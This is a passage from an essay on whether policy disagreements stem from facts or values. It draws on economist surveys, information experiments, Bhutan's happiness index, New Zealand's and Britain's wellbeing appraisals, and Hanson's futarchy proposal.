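Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, did this with people who should know the facts. In the summer of 1996 they sent questionnaires to specialists in labor economics and public economics at 40 leading American universities. They received replies from 65 labor economists, a response rate of 39 percent, and 69 public economists, or 66 percent.

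The respondents rated policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favor). They gave their best estimates of relevant quantities, such as how many teenagers lose their jobs when the minimum wage rises. They also answered four questions about values, covering redistribution, efficiency versus equity, and individual versus social responsibility.

The specialists disagreed about policy almost as much as if their answers had been spread evenly across the scale. At least three-quarters of them took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a 25-cent-a-gallon increase in the gasoline tax. Their policy opinions correlated much more strongly with their values than with their estimates. The typical correlation between a policy opinion and a values answer was 0.53 in labor economics and 0.35 in public economics, compared with 0.18 and 0.13 between a policy opinion and an estimate. The correlation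 with estimates was hardly higher where economic theory connects the estimate to the policy.

The table gives results for eight proposals. Each percentage is the share of the variation in support that Fuchs and colleagues could account for using only the relevant estimates or only a summary of the values answers.

| Proposal | Estimates alone | Values alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 3% | 51% |
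| Raise cash welfare payments (labor economists) | 4% | 47% |
| Let workers form a union by signing cards | 11% | 36% |
| End affirmative action | 20% | 28% |
| Raise the gasoline tax | under 1% | 21% |
| Expand tax-favored retirement accounts | 18% | 19% |
| Have states, not localities, pay for schools | 24% | 11% |
| Require personal retirement accounts | 9% | 2% |

Friedman's own example, the minimum wage, supports his claim least. The median labor economist expected a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage to reduce teenage employment by 1 percent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from no loss to a 3 percent loss. Economists who expected larger losses were not reliably less supportive of a rise. Once the researchers accounted for values, the economists' estimates of job losses did not further help predict their opinions.

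Some of the other proposals fit his claim better. Economists who thought that state funding would raise test scores were more likely to support it, and their estimates of this effect predicted their opinions better than their values did. Those who attributed more of the pay gap between men and women to discrimination were less willing to end affirmative action.

The survey may understate the role of facts for two reasons. First, economists may have understood the factual questions differently from one another. Fuchs and colleagues thought it was straightforward to ask what share of wealth the richest 1 percent own, but respondents were unsure whether to count assets such as pensions, and the middle half of the answers ran from 20 to 50 percent. Confusion like this weakens any connection between estimates and opinions.

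The other reason is that the questions about values partly measured beliefs. An economist may favor efficiency over equity because she thinks redistribution does great damage to the economy. When Fuchs and colleagues asked about redistribution again, supposing no loss of efficiency, support rose by about 12 points among labor economists and 16 among public economists. So some of the opposition to redistribution rested on a prediction that it would reduce efficiency. But the values answers seem to have been more than summaries of policy opinions, because they correlated more closely with each other than the policy opinions did. The typical correlation between two values answers was 0.71, compared with 0.39 between two policy opinions in labor economics and 0.20 in public economics.

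Economists seem to think that their disagreements about taxes are partly about values. *Taxing Capital and Labor*, a Kent Clark Center poll of prominent American economists, asked whether economists often give different advice on taxes partly because they hold different views about choosing between average prosperity and redistribution. Of the 32 who responded, 29 agreed, one was uncertain and two had no opinion. Robert Hall of Stanford commented that the key quantity describes how society should trade off gains to different people, and added, "We don't agree on that." This quantity serves the same purpose as the number *a* in the example of the ten people. David Autor of MIT attributed the different advice both to differences in social preferences and to differences in beliefs about how strongly people respond to taxes.

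Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez (2024), in *Consensus among economists 2020*, compared surveys of members of the American Economic Association over four decades and found growing consensus on many propositions, including on income distribution. Most respondents now support government policies that reduce inequality. Friedman might have welcomed the trend as a sign that research narrows disputes, but support for reducing inequality also depends on caring about it, so economists' values may have changed along with their estimates.

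The longest test has been the minimum wage. The economist Richard McKenzie, who opposes minimum wages, concludes in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Friedman was far too optimistic about what research would settle. He estimates that more than 95 percent of published studies find that a higher minimum reduces employment, though usually only slightly. When California raised the minimum for large fast-food chains to $20 an hour, one study estimated that fast-food employment fell by 2.7 percent relative to the rest of the country, or about 18,000 jobs. According to McKenzie, supporters of minimum wages emphasize the small percentage, while opponents emphasize the number of jobs.

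Both figures come from the same estimate. Someone who accepts it still has to decide whether higher pay for hundreds of thousands of workers makes up for 18,000 lost jobs, the kind of choice that divided the ten people. The facts are also still disputed. A study by David Card and Alan Krueger found no loss of fast-food jobs when New Jersey raised its minimum wage. McKenzie argues that employers offset higher wages by cutting benefits and demanding more work, which would leave even workers who keep their jobs worse off. Many supporters might change their minds if they became convinced of this.

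### Giving people the correct facts

Experimenters can also tell a random half of a group some fact and then compare the policy opinions of the two halves. If the informed half believes the fact but has the same opinions as the other half, the disagreement seems to come from something other than beliefs about that fact.

Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva published the best-known experiments of this kind on redistribution in 2015. About 4,000 Americans took part online, and some were shown information such as where their own income placed them in the national distribution. The information made people much more worried about inequality but barely changed their views on most taxes and benefits. But telling people that only about one person in a thousand would ever face the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die, roughly doubled support for it.

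*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), by Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, reports seven experiments conducted over 11 years. Americans greatly overestimate how many people in the country were born abroad. Participants who saw the true figure lowered their estimates, but their attitudes towards immigration hardly changed.

More recent results look similar. Palomino and Sebastian (2026), in *Wealth inequality and preferences in the design of a Wealth Tax*, asked representative samples in Britain and Spain in 2023 how they thought wealth was distributed, then showed some of them the real distribution. Those who saw it corrected their view of inequality but did not change their support for a wealth tax.

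These people's opinions may still rest on beliefs about facts, because a correction changes someone's opinion of a policy only if the opinion depended on the mistaken belief. Suppose a man opposes immigration because he thinks it lowers his wages. If he learns that immigrants are 14 percent of the population and not 30 percent, he may believe it and still expect lower wages. He and a supporter of immigration could disagree only about its effect on wages, which is also a question of fact. This may also explain why the estate tax was an exception, since the information was about who pays that tax.

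People may also distrust whoever would carry out the policy. Kuziemko and her colleagues found that Americans' low trust in government partly explained the small effects. Someone can be appalled by inequality and still oppose a new benefit because they predict that officials will waste the money.

In other cases, opinions have little room to change. Palomino and Sebastian found that support for a wealth tax was already high, so they also asked how rich someone should be before paying it. Correct information lowered the threshold that some Spanish supporters preferred, with the largest effect among those who thought inequality unfair and also trusted that taxes are useful and well spent. The same fact can therefore matter to one person and not to another because of their other beliefs and their values, and averaging the results hides both influences.

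When information does change people's opinions, this does not prove that they share an aim either. Haslberger, Elkjær and Ansell (2025), in *Wealth Tax Preferences in an Age of Inequality*, argue that renters with little wealth lack the information they would need to favor taxes that are in their own interest. If those renters learned more, they might disagree more with the homeowners who oppose such taxes. The six and the four would react in the same way if each wanted only their own happiness.

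### Measuring what people would do for the poor

A better approach is to measure values by what people do. To calculate the best income tax, economists need to know a fact, how much less income people report when taxes rise, and a value judgment, how much a society values an extra dollar for a poor household. In *Positive versus Normative Disagreement in Optimal Income Taxation*, Rodemeier and Sun combined 1,200 published estimates of how reported income responds to taxes with experiments in which 7,500 American adults transferred real money to households at different income levels. They concluded that disagreement about redistribution explains up to 85 percent of the uncertainty about the best tax rates.

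That would be strong evidence against Friedman if it meant conservatives and liberals have opposite aims. But in a 2026 version of the research, Rodemeier and Sun report strong concern for the poor across the political spectrum. The transfers people made implied tax rates far more progressive than any existing political agenda. People vote for less redistribution than that because they dislike having the government do it. Liberals worry about misuse of public funds, while conservatives object in principle to coercion and to the taking of property.

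On this evidence, Friedman was right that people on both sides want something similar for the poor. The liberals' worry also fits his account, because auditors can find out how much money governments waste. The conservatives' objection does not, because someone who thinks it is wrong to force people to give will still think so whatever the auditors find. Their objection illustrates Myrdal's point that people care about means as well as ends.

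A writer at Econlib, a free-market website, thinks that this is the real division between left and right. He quotes the philosopher Dan Moller, who argues that libertarians and their opponents may care equally about equality or poverty, and differ over "whether it is permissible for the state to use force" to promote such values. Not everyone on the right is a libertarian, and many conservatives support the use of state force against drugs or illegal immigration. But where Moller is right, the parties could share every goal and still disagree about whether force is permissible, which is not a question about what works.

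Economists usually assume that tax policy should maximize total well-being, but Weinzierl, in *The Promise of Positive Optimal Taxation*, found that most people in a survey rejected what this purely utilitarian standard implies. They preferred policies based at least partly on equal sacrifice, the principle that taxes should reduce everyone's well-being by the same amount.

### Alexander's argument about value differences

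Many people nonetheless believe that their opponents want fundamentally different things. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory gives this view some support. According to the theory, liberals care mostly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and purity. A blogger called Ozy concluded from the psychological evidence that, by Ozy's own values, "about half the country is evil". If so, debate is pointless, and it makes more sense to shame the other side and teach its children differently.

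The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018). His main example is foreign aid. If one person thinks aid helps poor countries and another thinks it props up corrupt governments, they disagree about facts. If the second person instead thinks a country should look after only its own citizens, they seem to disagree about values.

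Alexander doubts that people hold such principles consistently. He has never heard anyone who says that foreigners count equally make a serious proposal to move most of the budget of Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, to clinics in Africa, where a dollar would do more. Some conservatives who say that a country should look after its own supported sending help to Japan after the 2011 tsunami. He thinks almost everyone has some instinct to favor people close to them and some instinct to help strangers, and that people build a principle out of one instinct and dismiss the other as noise. In his view, people's values therefore lie along a continuum, with a few perfectly consistent people at each end.

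He adds that opinions on immigration have changed too quickly to reflect fixed values. He reads the polls as showing that half of the liberals who could not understand opposition to immigration in 2018 had opposed it ten years earlier, and that Republicans were 50 percent friendlier to immigrants in 2002 than in 2010. He says people had instincts on both sides all along and changed which ones they voiced when it was politically convenient.

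The polls are weaker evidence than they look, because different people may call themselves liberal or Republican at different times. If opponents of immigration move from one party to the other, both parties' averages change without anyone changing their mind. Even if every individual did change their mind, this would give Friedman's view little support, because people who change their position to follow their party have not learned anything about the effects of immigration.

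Alexander concedes that some differences are basic. He and a former girlfriend agreed on 99 percent of political questions, but she thought it morally good to create extra happy people and he did not. They debated this about a dozen times without getting any closer to agreement. It is the same dispute as whether a society of twenty people is better than a society of ten. He also wouldn't mind losing half of all species if they were obscure snails and sponges and he got something useful in return, which horrifies some environmentalists who vote as he does. These differences do not line up with political parties, and a side that crushed its opponents would soon find that its own members differed too.

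This is a good argument for tolerance, but it gives less support to the collapse claim, because differences of degree can still decide a policy. Among the ten people, someone whose number *a* is 0.7 will choose X and someone whose number is 0.9 will choose Y, even though their values are almost the same. Alexander acknowledges this when he writes that the foreign aid budget "still has to be some specific number" and that people with different principles will have to fight over it.

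*Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, a follow-up on Slate Star Codex, suggests that values differ because some people have gone further than others from calculating effects to valuing rules of thumb for their own sake. People need such rules because they can't calculate the effects of everything they do. Punishing wrongdoers, for instance, deters crime. People feel the need to punish as anger, then come to think of justice as something that a crime has upset, and some end up wanting criminals to suffer even if it deters nobody. The love of nature may similarly have begun as a way of finding fertile land.

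If Alexander is right, many social goals began as means to something else. That does not make them means now, just as Mill's miser first wanted money for what it would buy but came to want it for itself. Alexander sees that concern for happiness may have a similar origin. People may have begun to care about others' happiness because helpful neighbours got help in return, and utilitarians then made it the highest good. So if a defender of the reduction claim dismisses justice as a leftover rule of thumb, concern for everyone's happiness could be dismissed for the same reason.

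Mistakes Were Made's later reply on Substack, *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All*, goes further than Alexander. Before the United States struck Iran, one poll found only 23 percent of Republicans in favor of an attack, while another found only 27 percent opposed. The blogger attributes the gap to the second poll's wording, which made the attack conditional on a fact, apparently about Iran's pursuit of a nuclear weapon. On this view, the person who opposes aid to Africa but supports it for Japan is consistent, because he has conditions in mind, such as that the aid will not be stolen and that there is no better use for the money at home, and thinks that only Japan meets them.

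This fits Friedman's view, since researchers can check whether a country meets the conditions. But the blogger asks why years of studies showing that some aid works have not won such people over, and answers that they are biased and find it hard to rethink their views. He wonders whether an unwillingness to rethink is itself a kind of value. A commenter, citing Berlin, offers a simpler explanation. People want several things at once, and in Iran's case wanting to avoid war conflicts with wanting to stop a hostile country from getting the bomb. The polls can't show which explanation is right, because someone who would support an attack only if Iran were building a bomb has both a belief about Iran and a view about how much war is worth accepting to prevent the bomb.

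### Choosing facts to fit a side

All these studies treat facts and values as separate inputs. Friedman himself warned that "laymen and experts alike" are tempted to shape factual conclusions to suit their values. If they do, a dispute that comes from their values can look like a dispute about facts.

There is evidence that experts' factual judgments are related to their politics and values. *Even professional economists can't escape political bias* (Lakdawala, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 40 years of forecasts that economists made for the Wall Street Journal under their own names. Republican-leaning forecasters predicted stronger growth than Democrats did when a Republican was president, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result, even though they had professional reasons to be right. *The Moral Narratives of Economists* reports a survey in which economists' moral judgments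 were related to their views on empirical propositions. In the 1996 survey, 30 percent of the correlations between labor economists' values and their factual estimates were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance.

Bryan Caplan's earlier analysis found much less of a pattern. In *Me on Economists' Ideological Divide*, an excerpt on his blog Bet On It, he calls economists' disagreements "surprisingly random". He tested many characteristics, including income, gender and job security, and several rarely mattered for economists even where they mattered for the public.

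Among ordinary voters, part of the factual disagreement may be a show of loyalty. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, surveyed Americans before and after the 2024 presidential election about future inflation and paid a random group of them for accuracy. Without payment, Democrats and Republicans gave very different forecasts, and the gap reversed when control of the White House changed. Payment reduced the gap by about 70 percent, so most of it came from people who could give a less partisan answer when they had a reason to.

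However, PsyPost reports that a study by the political scientist Matthew Graham found that partisans' differing ratings of the economy after the same election were sincere. The two studies asked about different things, and it is easier to pay people for an accurate inflation forecast than for an accurate opinion of whether the economy is good.

Sincere partisans may trust different sources. In *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024), people read an economic argument about a trade agreement, in some cases alongside the source's position on a moral issue such as abortion. The argument persuaded them less when they disagreed with the source's moral position, but hardly any more when they agreed with it. If moral agreement simply made a source more credible, it should have increased persuasion about as much as disagreement reduced it. The result also suggests how views on unrelated questions come to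 line up. Opponents and supporters of abortion rights may begin with similar views on trade and end up with different ones because each group discounts what the other's economists say.

It is hard to say whether the resulting dispute over trade is about facts or values. The two groups now make different predictions, so by Friedman's test they disagree about facts. But they would not disagree about these facts without a moral disagreement about something else, and more research on trade will not help if each group believes only its own researchers. Stevenson asked whether attitudes differ because beliefs do, but here the difference in attitudes led to the difference in beliefs.

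One way to find out what a dispute is about is to ask people beforehand which findings would change their minds. Fuchs and colleagues did not ask economists this but recommended that future surveys do so. Suppose an economist says she would stop supporting a higher minimum wage if it cost 5 percent of teenagers their jobs, and she does stop when the evidence arrives. Her disagreement was about facts. An economist who can name no such number probably wants the law for some other reason.

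## Governments that have taken happiness as their aim

When a government declares happiness to be its aim, its officials have to write down what will count as success, so they come closer than most economists to saying in advance which findings would change their minds. If all social goals do come down to happiness, we would expect people in such a country to keep arguing about which policies work but to stop arguing about what to aim at.

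### France in 1793 and Bentham's laws

The declaration of rights at the start of France's 1793 constitution opens, "The aim of society is the common happiness." The next sentence gives government the narrower job of guaranteeing people's natural rights, which the second article lists as equality, liberty, security and property. Voters approved the constitution that summer, but the revolutionary leaders suspended it until the end of the war, and it never took effect.

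In 1796 the journalist Gracchus Babeuf plotted an uprising to restore the constitution. He argued that common happiness required the abolition of private property, which the second article protects. The authorities uncovered the plot and guillotined him the following year. His quarrel with the defenders of property was at least partly about what would make people happy.

In an attack on an earlier French declaration, Jeremy Bentham called its talk of natural rights "nonsense upon stilts". He wanted legislators to judge every law by its effect on happiness alone. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he told them to estimate, for each person a law affects, how intense, lasting, certain and near each pleasure or pain will be, and whether it will lead to further pleasures or pains. Then they should add up the results for everyone. He did not expect anyone to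 do the whole calculation before every decision, only to keep it in view.

In his writings on civil law, Bentham divided happiness into four subordinate aims: subsistence, abundance, equality and security. He thought equality increases happiness, because a pound adds more to a poor person's happiness than to a rich person's. But where the two conflicted, he put security before equality, since people who feared for their property would stop working and saving, and everyone would end up poorer.

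These are claims about cause and effect, so evidence could in principle have settled a dispute between Bentham and a Babeuf who cared only about happiness. Babeuf's ally Sylvain Maréchal would have been harder to persuade, because he seems to have wanted equality for its own sake. In his *Manifesto of the Equals*, he demanded real equality or death, and accepted that all the arts might perish for it.

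### Bhutan's index

Bhutan has gone further than any other country in making happiness an official aim. Its king began to speak of Gross National Happiness in the 1970s, as a rival to gross national product. In *Bhutan Gross National Happiness*, Bhutanese officials quote the constitution, which obliges the state to promote the conditions for pursuing Gross National Happiness. They also describe the "end objective" of Gross National Happiness as a "just, equal and harmonious society". On that wording, the pursuit of happiness is for the sake of justice and equality, which reverses the claim that all social goals come down to happiness.

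To measure progress, researchers interview thousands of people about nine areas of life, or domains. Inquirer's *Gross National Happiness* lists them as psychological wellbeing, health, time use, education, culture, community, government, ecology and living standards. The domains count equally, and life satisfaction is a third of psychological wellbeing, so it makes up 1/27 of a person's score, or less than 4 percent. This small share suits a country where most people in one survey did not think a perfect person would be very happy.

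According to Daily Bhutan's *How does Bhutan measure Gross National Happiness (GNH)?*, people who score above 76 percent are "deeply happy" and those below 50 percent are "unhappy". A gloomy, dissatisfied man can count as deeply happy, with a score of 89 percent, if he does well enough in the eight domains other than psychological wellbeing. A cheerful woman who does well only in psychological wellbeing, health, time use and community scores 44 percent and counts as unhappy.

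Asia News Network (2023) reported that 93.6 percent of Bhutanese "report feeling happy". The figure appears to include everyone who scored at least half the possible marks, whatever they said about their feelings.

Bhutan adopted happiness in the broad sense, and researchers, not voters, decided what goes into it. *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index* lists 13 trials of the indicators, followed by choices of thresholds and weights. Experts can test whether people understand a question about festivals, but they cannot show by testing that culture deserves the same weight as health.

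Whether Bhutan appears to have improved can depend on how the parts of its Gross National Happiness (GNH) index are weighted. The index rose from 0.756 in 2015 to 0.781 in 2022. *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023), from OPHI, the Oxford research centre that works with Bhutan on the index, attributes the rise mainly to better housing, incomes, schooling, services and literacy, along with more positive emotions. Healthy days and cultural and political participation declined. Someone who cared most about tradition could accept every figure in the survey and conclude that Bhutan had got worse.

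The index also does not settle whose happiness counts. Around 1990 the government enforced a national code of dress and conduct and tightened its citizenship rules, and about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were forced out. The surveys cover only people who live in Bhutan, so the refugees' misery could not lower the score.

Bhutan's parties share the aim of happiness but still compete for power. In the 2024 election, the governing party did not reach the final round, and a rival won 30 of the 47 seats (BTI 2026). That result alone doesn't show whether voters disagreed about aims or wanted a more competent government.

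### New Zealand's wellbeing budget and its repeal

New Zealand's finance minister, Grant Robertson, presented a "Wellbeing Budget" in 2019 and asked ministers to show how their spending would serve a few priorities, including mental health and child wellbeing. The next year, the Labour-led government wrote the approach into law (Edwards, 2025, *Era of Wellbeing Budgets is over*), requiring finance ministers to state wellbeing objectives and the Treasury to report regularly on the country's wellbeing.

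The government that took office in 2023 removed both duties. The *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2025) proposed the repeal, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, said that a strong economy and better public services advance the country's wellbeing. She wanted the Treasury to give up "hazy feel-good ideas that sound nice" (Inside Government, 2026). The Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group that backed her, argued that "real wellbeing" comes from opportunities in an economy with low inflation, stable debt and rising incomes.

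This supports the looser collapse claim better than anything in Bhutan does. Both sides said they wanted New Zealanders to live well but disagreed about whether a government achieves this by pursuing wellbeing directly or by looking after the economy. The idea also did not belong to one party. WEAll Aotearoa's *Public Finance Act Submission*, which opposed the repeal, traces the Treasury's wellbeing framework to the government of John Key, who led Willis's own party.

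But the two sides never agreed on a measure that could show who was right. If incomes and loneliness both rose for five years, Robertson's supporters could call that a failure and Willis's supporters could call it a success, and both could say that wellbeing was their aim. The repeal also ended the official report that would have presented such figures together.

Although the law is no longer in force, officials can still count wellbeing when they compare projects. Carnegie UK's *Wellbeing Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026) describes the Treasury's spreadsheet, in use since 2015, which contains values for nearly 300 effects, including changes in life satisfaction.

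### A British appraisal, step by step

The British Treasury puts a monetary value on happiness, though Britain has never declared happiness the aim of government. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) recommends valuing a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10, at £13,000 in 2019 prices. Officials call such a rise a WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year.

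The price is the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the lower figure matches the value the government already places on a year of healthy life, and the upper one comes from studies of what people would pay for more satisfaction. *The C-WELLBY* (2025) puts the midpoint at £15,920 in 2024 prices. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update the guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 text and did not promise to update it.

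A study for the government's housing agency shows how officials use the price. In England, councils must house some homeless families in temporary accommodation, such as hostels and hotel rooms, until they find something permanent. *Measuring the Wellbeing Impacts of Temporary Accommodation & Social Housing* (Roberts, Wells and colleagues, 2025) valued a move from temporary accommodation into social housing, where rents are below market level. An appraisal of new social housing could use its figures as follows.

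1. Ministers set the objective, which here is to get families out of temporary accommodation. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the main manual for appraisals, leaves objectives to ministers and tells officials to reject any option that does not meet them. It also counts only the benefits to UK residents. Both the choice of objective and the limit to residents are value judgements.

2. Researchers choose a measure. Roberts and colleagues surveyed 2,007 people in temporary accommodation and 334 who had left it for social housing within the past three years. Those who had left were more satisfied with life, felt happier and found what they did more worthwhile, but there was no reliable difference in anxiety. The Treasury has a price only for life satisfaction, so a value judgement enters here too. An official who cared most about peace of mind would have found no gain to count.

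3. The researchers estimate the effect. After allowing for differences in health, loneliness, money troubles and personal characteristics, they found a gap of 0.86 points. Other ways of adjusting gave gaps between 0.36 and 1.95. The lowest figure comes from also allowing for the quality of the home, which is part of what a family gains by moving. Which estimate is best is a question about causes, and no value judgement is needed to answer it.

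4. They multiply by the price. At nearly £16,000 a point, the move is worth £13,771 a year for each adult. Deciding how much money a point of satisfaction is worth is a value judgement, although evidence about what people would pay informs it. Counting each point equally, whoever gains it, is another.

5. They add the children. Parents rated their children's happiness about one point higher in social housing, which makes the move worth £16,133 a year per child. Roberts and colleagues assume that a parent's rating is as good as a measure of the child's life satisfaction, which further research could check. They give children the same value as adults "on the grounds of equity", which is openly a moral reason.

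6. Officials add up the years. For a parent with two children the gain comes to £46,037 a year. If it lasts for ten years, and each year counts 1.5 percent less than the one before, as the Treasury recommends for effects on life and health, the total is about £431,000. At the ordinary rate of 3.5 percent it would be about £396,000. How long the gain lasts is a question of fact. Counting a child's happiness in twenty years as worth about a quarter less than the same happiness today is mainly a value judgement.

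7. Ministers compare the total with the cost and decide. The Green Book calls value for money a "balanced judgement" that includes things nobody has priced. Even a project whose priced benefits are smaller than its costs may pass. So value judgements enter again at the end, and this time no figure records them.

Step 4 gives every point equal weight, so a rise from 2 to 3 counts the same as a rise from 7 to 8. One member of the ten-person society used this rule to choose policy X. The member who used logarithms would count the rise from 2 to 3 about three times as much. The difference matters for homeless families, because about two-thirds of the people surveyed in temporary accommodation rated their satisfaction below 5, and about a fifth rated it 0.

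The Treasury gives extra weight to people with low incomes. It divides the national median income by a group's own and raises the result to the power 1.3, so an extra pound for people on half the median income counts as about £2.46. The 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, so people who are miserable but not poor get no extra weight.

The MP who questioned Reeves said that expensive projects often do little for wellbeing, while much cheaper ones can have a dramatic effect. A government whose only aim was happiness would move money from the first kind to the second. The Green Book, however, forbids British officials to use summary figures to compare proposals with different objectives. They can use satisfaction per pound to choose between housing schemes, but not to decide whether to cancel a scheme and pay for therapists instead.

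### One goal or several

Some economists want to lift that restriction. Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Richard Layard argued in *A Happy Choice* (2020) that wellbeing should be the goal of government, measured mainly by citizens' own judgements of their lives. When people say how satisfied they are, they weigh health, money, friendship and everything else for themselves. On this view, governments respect citizens more by surveying their life satisfaction than by using a list like Bhutan's, on which researchers set the weights.

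This is a strong argument against official lists, but a person's satisfaction score covers only their own life. A retired teacher may be fully satisfied with her life and still want the government to treat prisoners fairly. Her survey answer reflects how much her pension and garden matter to her, but she would need a vote to express her concern for the prisoners.

The Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven makes a more modest case for happiness. In *The Place of Happiness in Pluralism*, published in Cato Unbound, he accepts that other things are valuable too but argues that happiness seldom conflicts with them. People are happiest in countries with democracy, respect for human rights and a decent standard of living. He also judges whether a society's mix of values suits human nature by whether people live long and happy lives under it.

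Veenhoven's evidence compares whole countries, so it is of little help with individual decisions. Freedom and happiness may go together across the world but still conflict over whether to ban a particular drug. If happiness never conflicted with other goals, a government would not need to choose between them. Veenhoven admits that people tend to be less happy where submission to authority and loyalty to a clan matter most, and he takes this as a reason for such societies to reconsider their values. An elder who thinks loyalty is a duty could accept the data without reconsidering, since duties are often unpleasant.

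Landes (2013), in *Happiness and Politics*, argues that even if happiness is the most important thing in a person's life, it takes a separate argument to show that governments should pursue it. Many people care about the meaning of life more than almost anything else, yet they do not want the state to promote an official answer. A government could avoid this problem by securing only the means to happiness, much like Rawls's primary goods. Landes finds this more attractive, but points out that theories of social justice already recommend it, so research on happiness would then make little difference.

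Sen also objects that people adapt to hardship. A poor labourer or a dominated wife may learn to want little and report being content, and a government that looked only at satisfaction would leave them as they are. Layard's side can answer that people adapt less than critics think, since unemployment and mental illness keep people unhappy for years. That is a good reply for those conditions. Where people have adapted, the disagreement is about whether contentment is enough, and more data will not resolve it.

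The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who did much to establish research on happiness, also oppose making governments maximise it. They expect that once funding depends on happiness scores, politicians will try to manipulate the scores and citizens will misreport how happy they are. An independent statistics office can limit manipulation by politicians, much as it does for unemployment figures, but nobody can easily check whether people who want a new hospital in their town are as unhappy as they claim.

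Frey and Stutzer also worry about how such a system would change its citizens. They found that residents of Swiss cantons with more rights to vote directly on laws were more satisfied with their lives, and that foreigners, who couldn't vote, benefited less. They concluded that people value having a say as well as getting good results. Someone who defends happiness as the aim of government can count that satisfaction as part of total happiness. But if having a say makes people happier, experts who settled everything by calculation would take away some of the happiness they were trying to produce.

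### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The American economist Robin Hanson has proposed a constitution, which he calls futarchy, that would write the division between ends and means into law. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, which he first circulated in 2000, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and keep revising it. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out according to future events, determine which policies are adopted.

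Suppose parliament scores welfare from 0 to 100, and somebody proposes a new tax. Traders can buy a contract that pays £1 for every point of welfare ten years from now if the tax becomes law, and returns their money if it doesn't. A matching contract pays out only if parliament keeps the old tax. Leaving aside interest and risk, each price should settle at the welfare traders expect in that case:

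price of the contract for the new tax = E(W | new tax)

price of the contract for the old tax = E(W | old tax)

where W is the future score. If the first contract trades at £62 and the second at £60, the market expects the new tax to be two points better, and it becomes law. Anyone who thinks the traders are wrong can make money by betting against them, which gives people with good information a reason to use it.

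One difficulty is that the prices show what traders expect if a policy passes, which may differ from what the policy causes. A country might pass an emergency flood law only after learning that a flood was coming. The price of the law's contract would be low because of the flood, even if the law saved many lives. Hanson's remedies include making sure that traders know whatever the decision-makers know, and deciding some cases at random.

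When parliament defines welfare, it has to settle the disputes of the ten-person society, and anyone who objects to a means, such as conscription, will want the definition to include that objection too. Hanson allows this, so representatives could write so many of their favourite policies into the definition that none were left to decide through the markets.

A measure also has to be available soon enough to pay the traders. Hanson suggests starting with something like national income and adding leisure, health and other goods. But people want national income mostly for what it leads to, so a vote to include it is partly a vote on what they believe its effects are. Willis and Robertson would have argued over the formula as they did over the budget.

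No national government has adopted the scheme. A government came closest to using such markets in 2003, when the Pentagon funded a project, which Hanson helped to design, for trading on political and military events in the Middle East. Two senators objected to the method itself, which they called betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled the project within a day or so.

The trials so far have mostly been in organisations that run on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. MetaDAO has decided proposals this way since late 2023. Traders price its token in one market on the assumption that a proposal passes and in another on the assumption that it fails, and the proposal passes if the first price is higher by a set margin. Values and methods can be separated fairly well there, because people who buy the token presumably want its price to rise and can sell if they want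 something else. Citizens who dislike their country's definition of welfare can't leave so easily.

In 2025 Optimism, a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions, tried the method on grants. Traders using play money forecast which projects would gain the most deposits from a grant, while the network's usual committee made its own choices. The traders' picks gained more in total than the committee's, but the traders had forecast gains several times larger. The organisers had measured deposits in dollars, so a project could look successful merely because the currency its users had deposited rose in price. People had to argue again about what to measure before they could judge the traders' choices.
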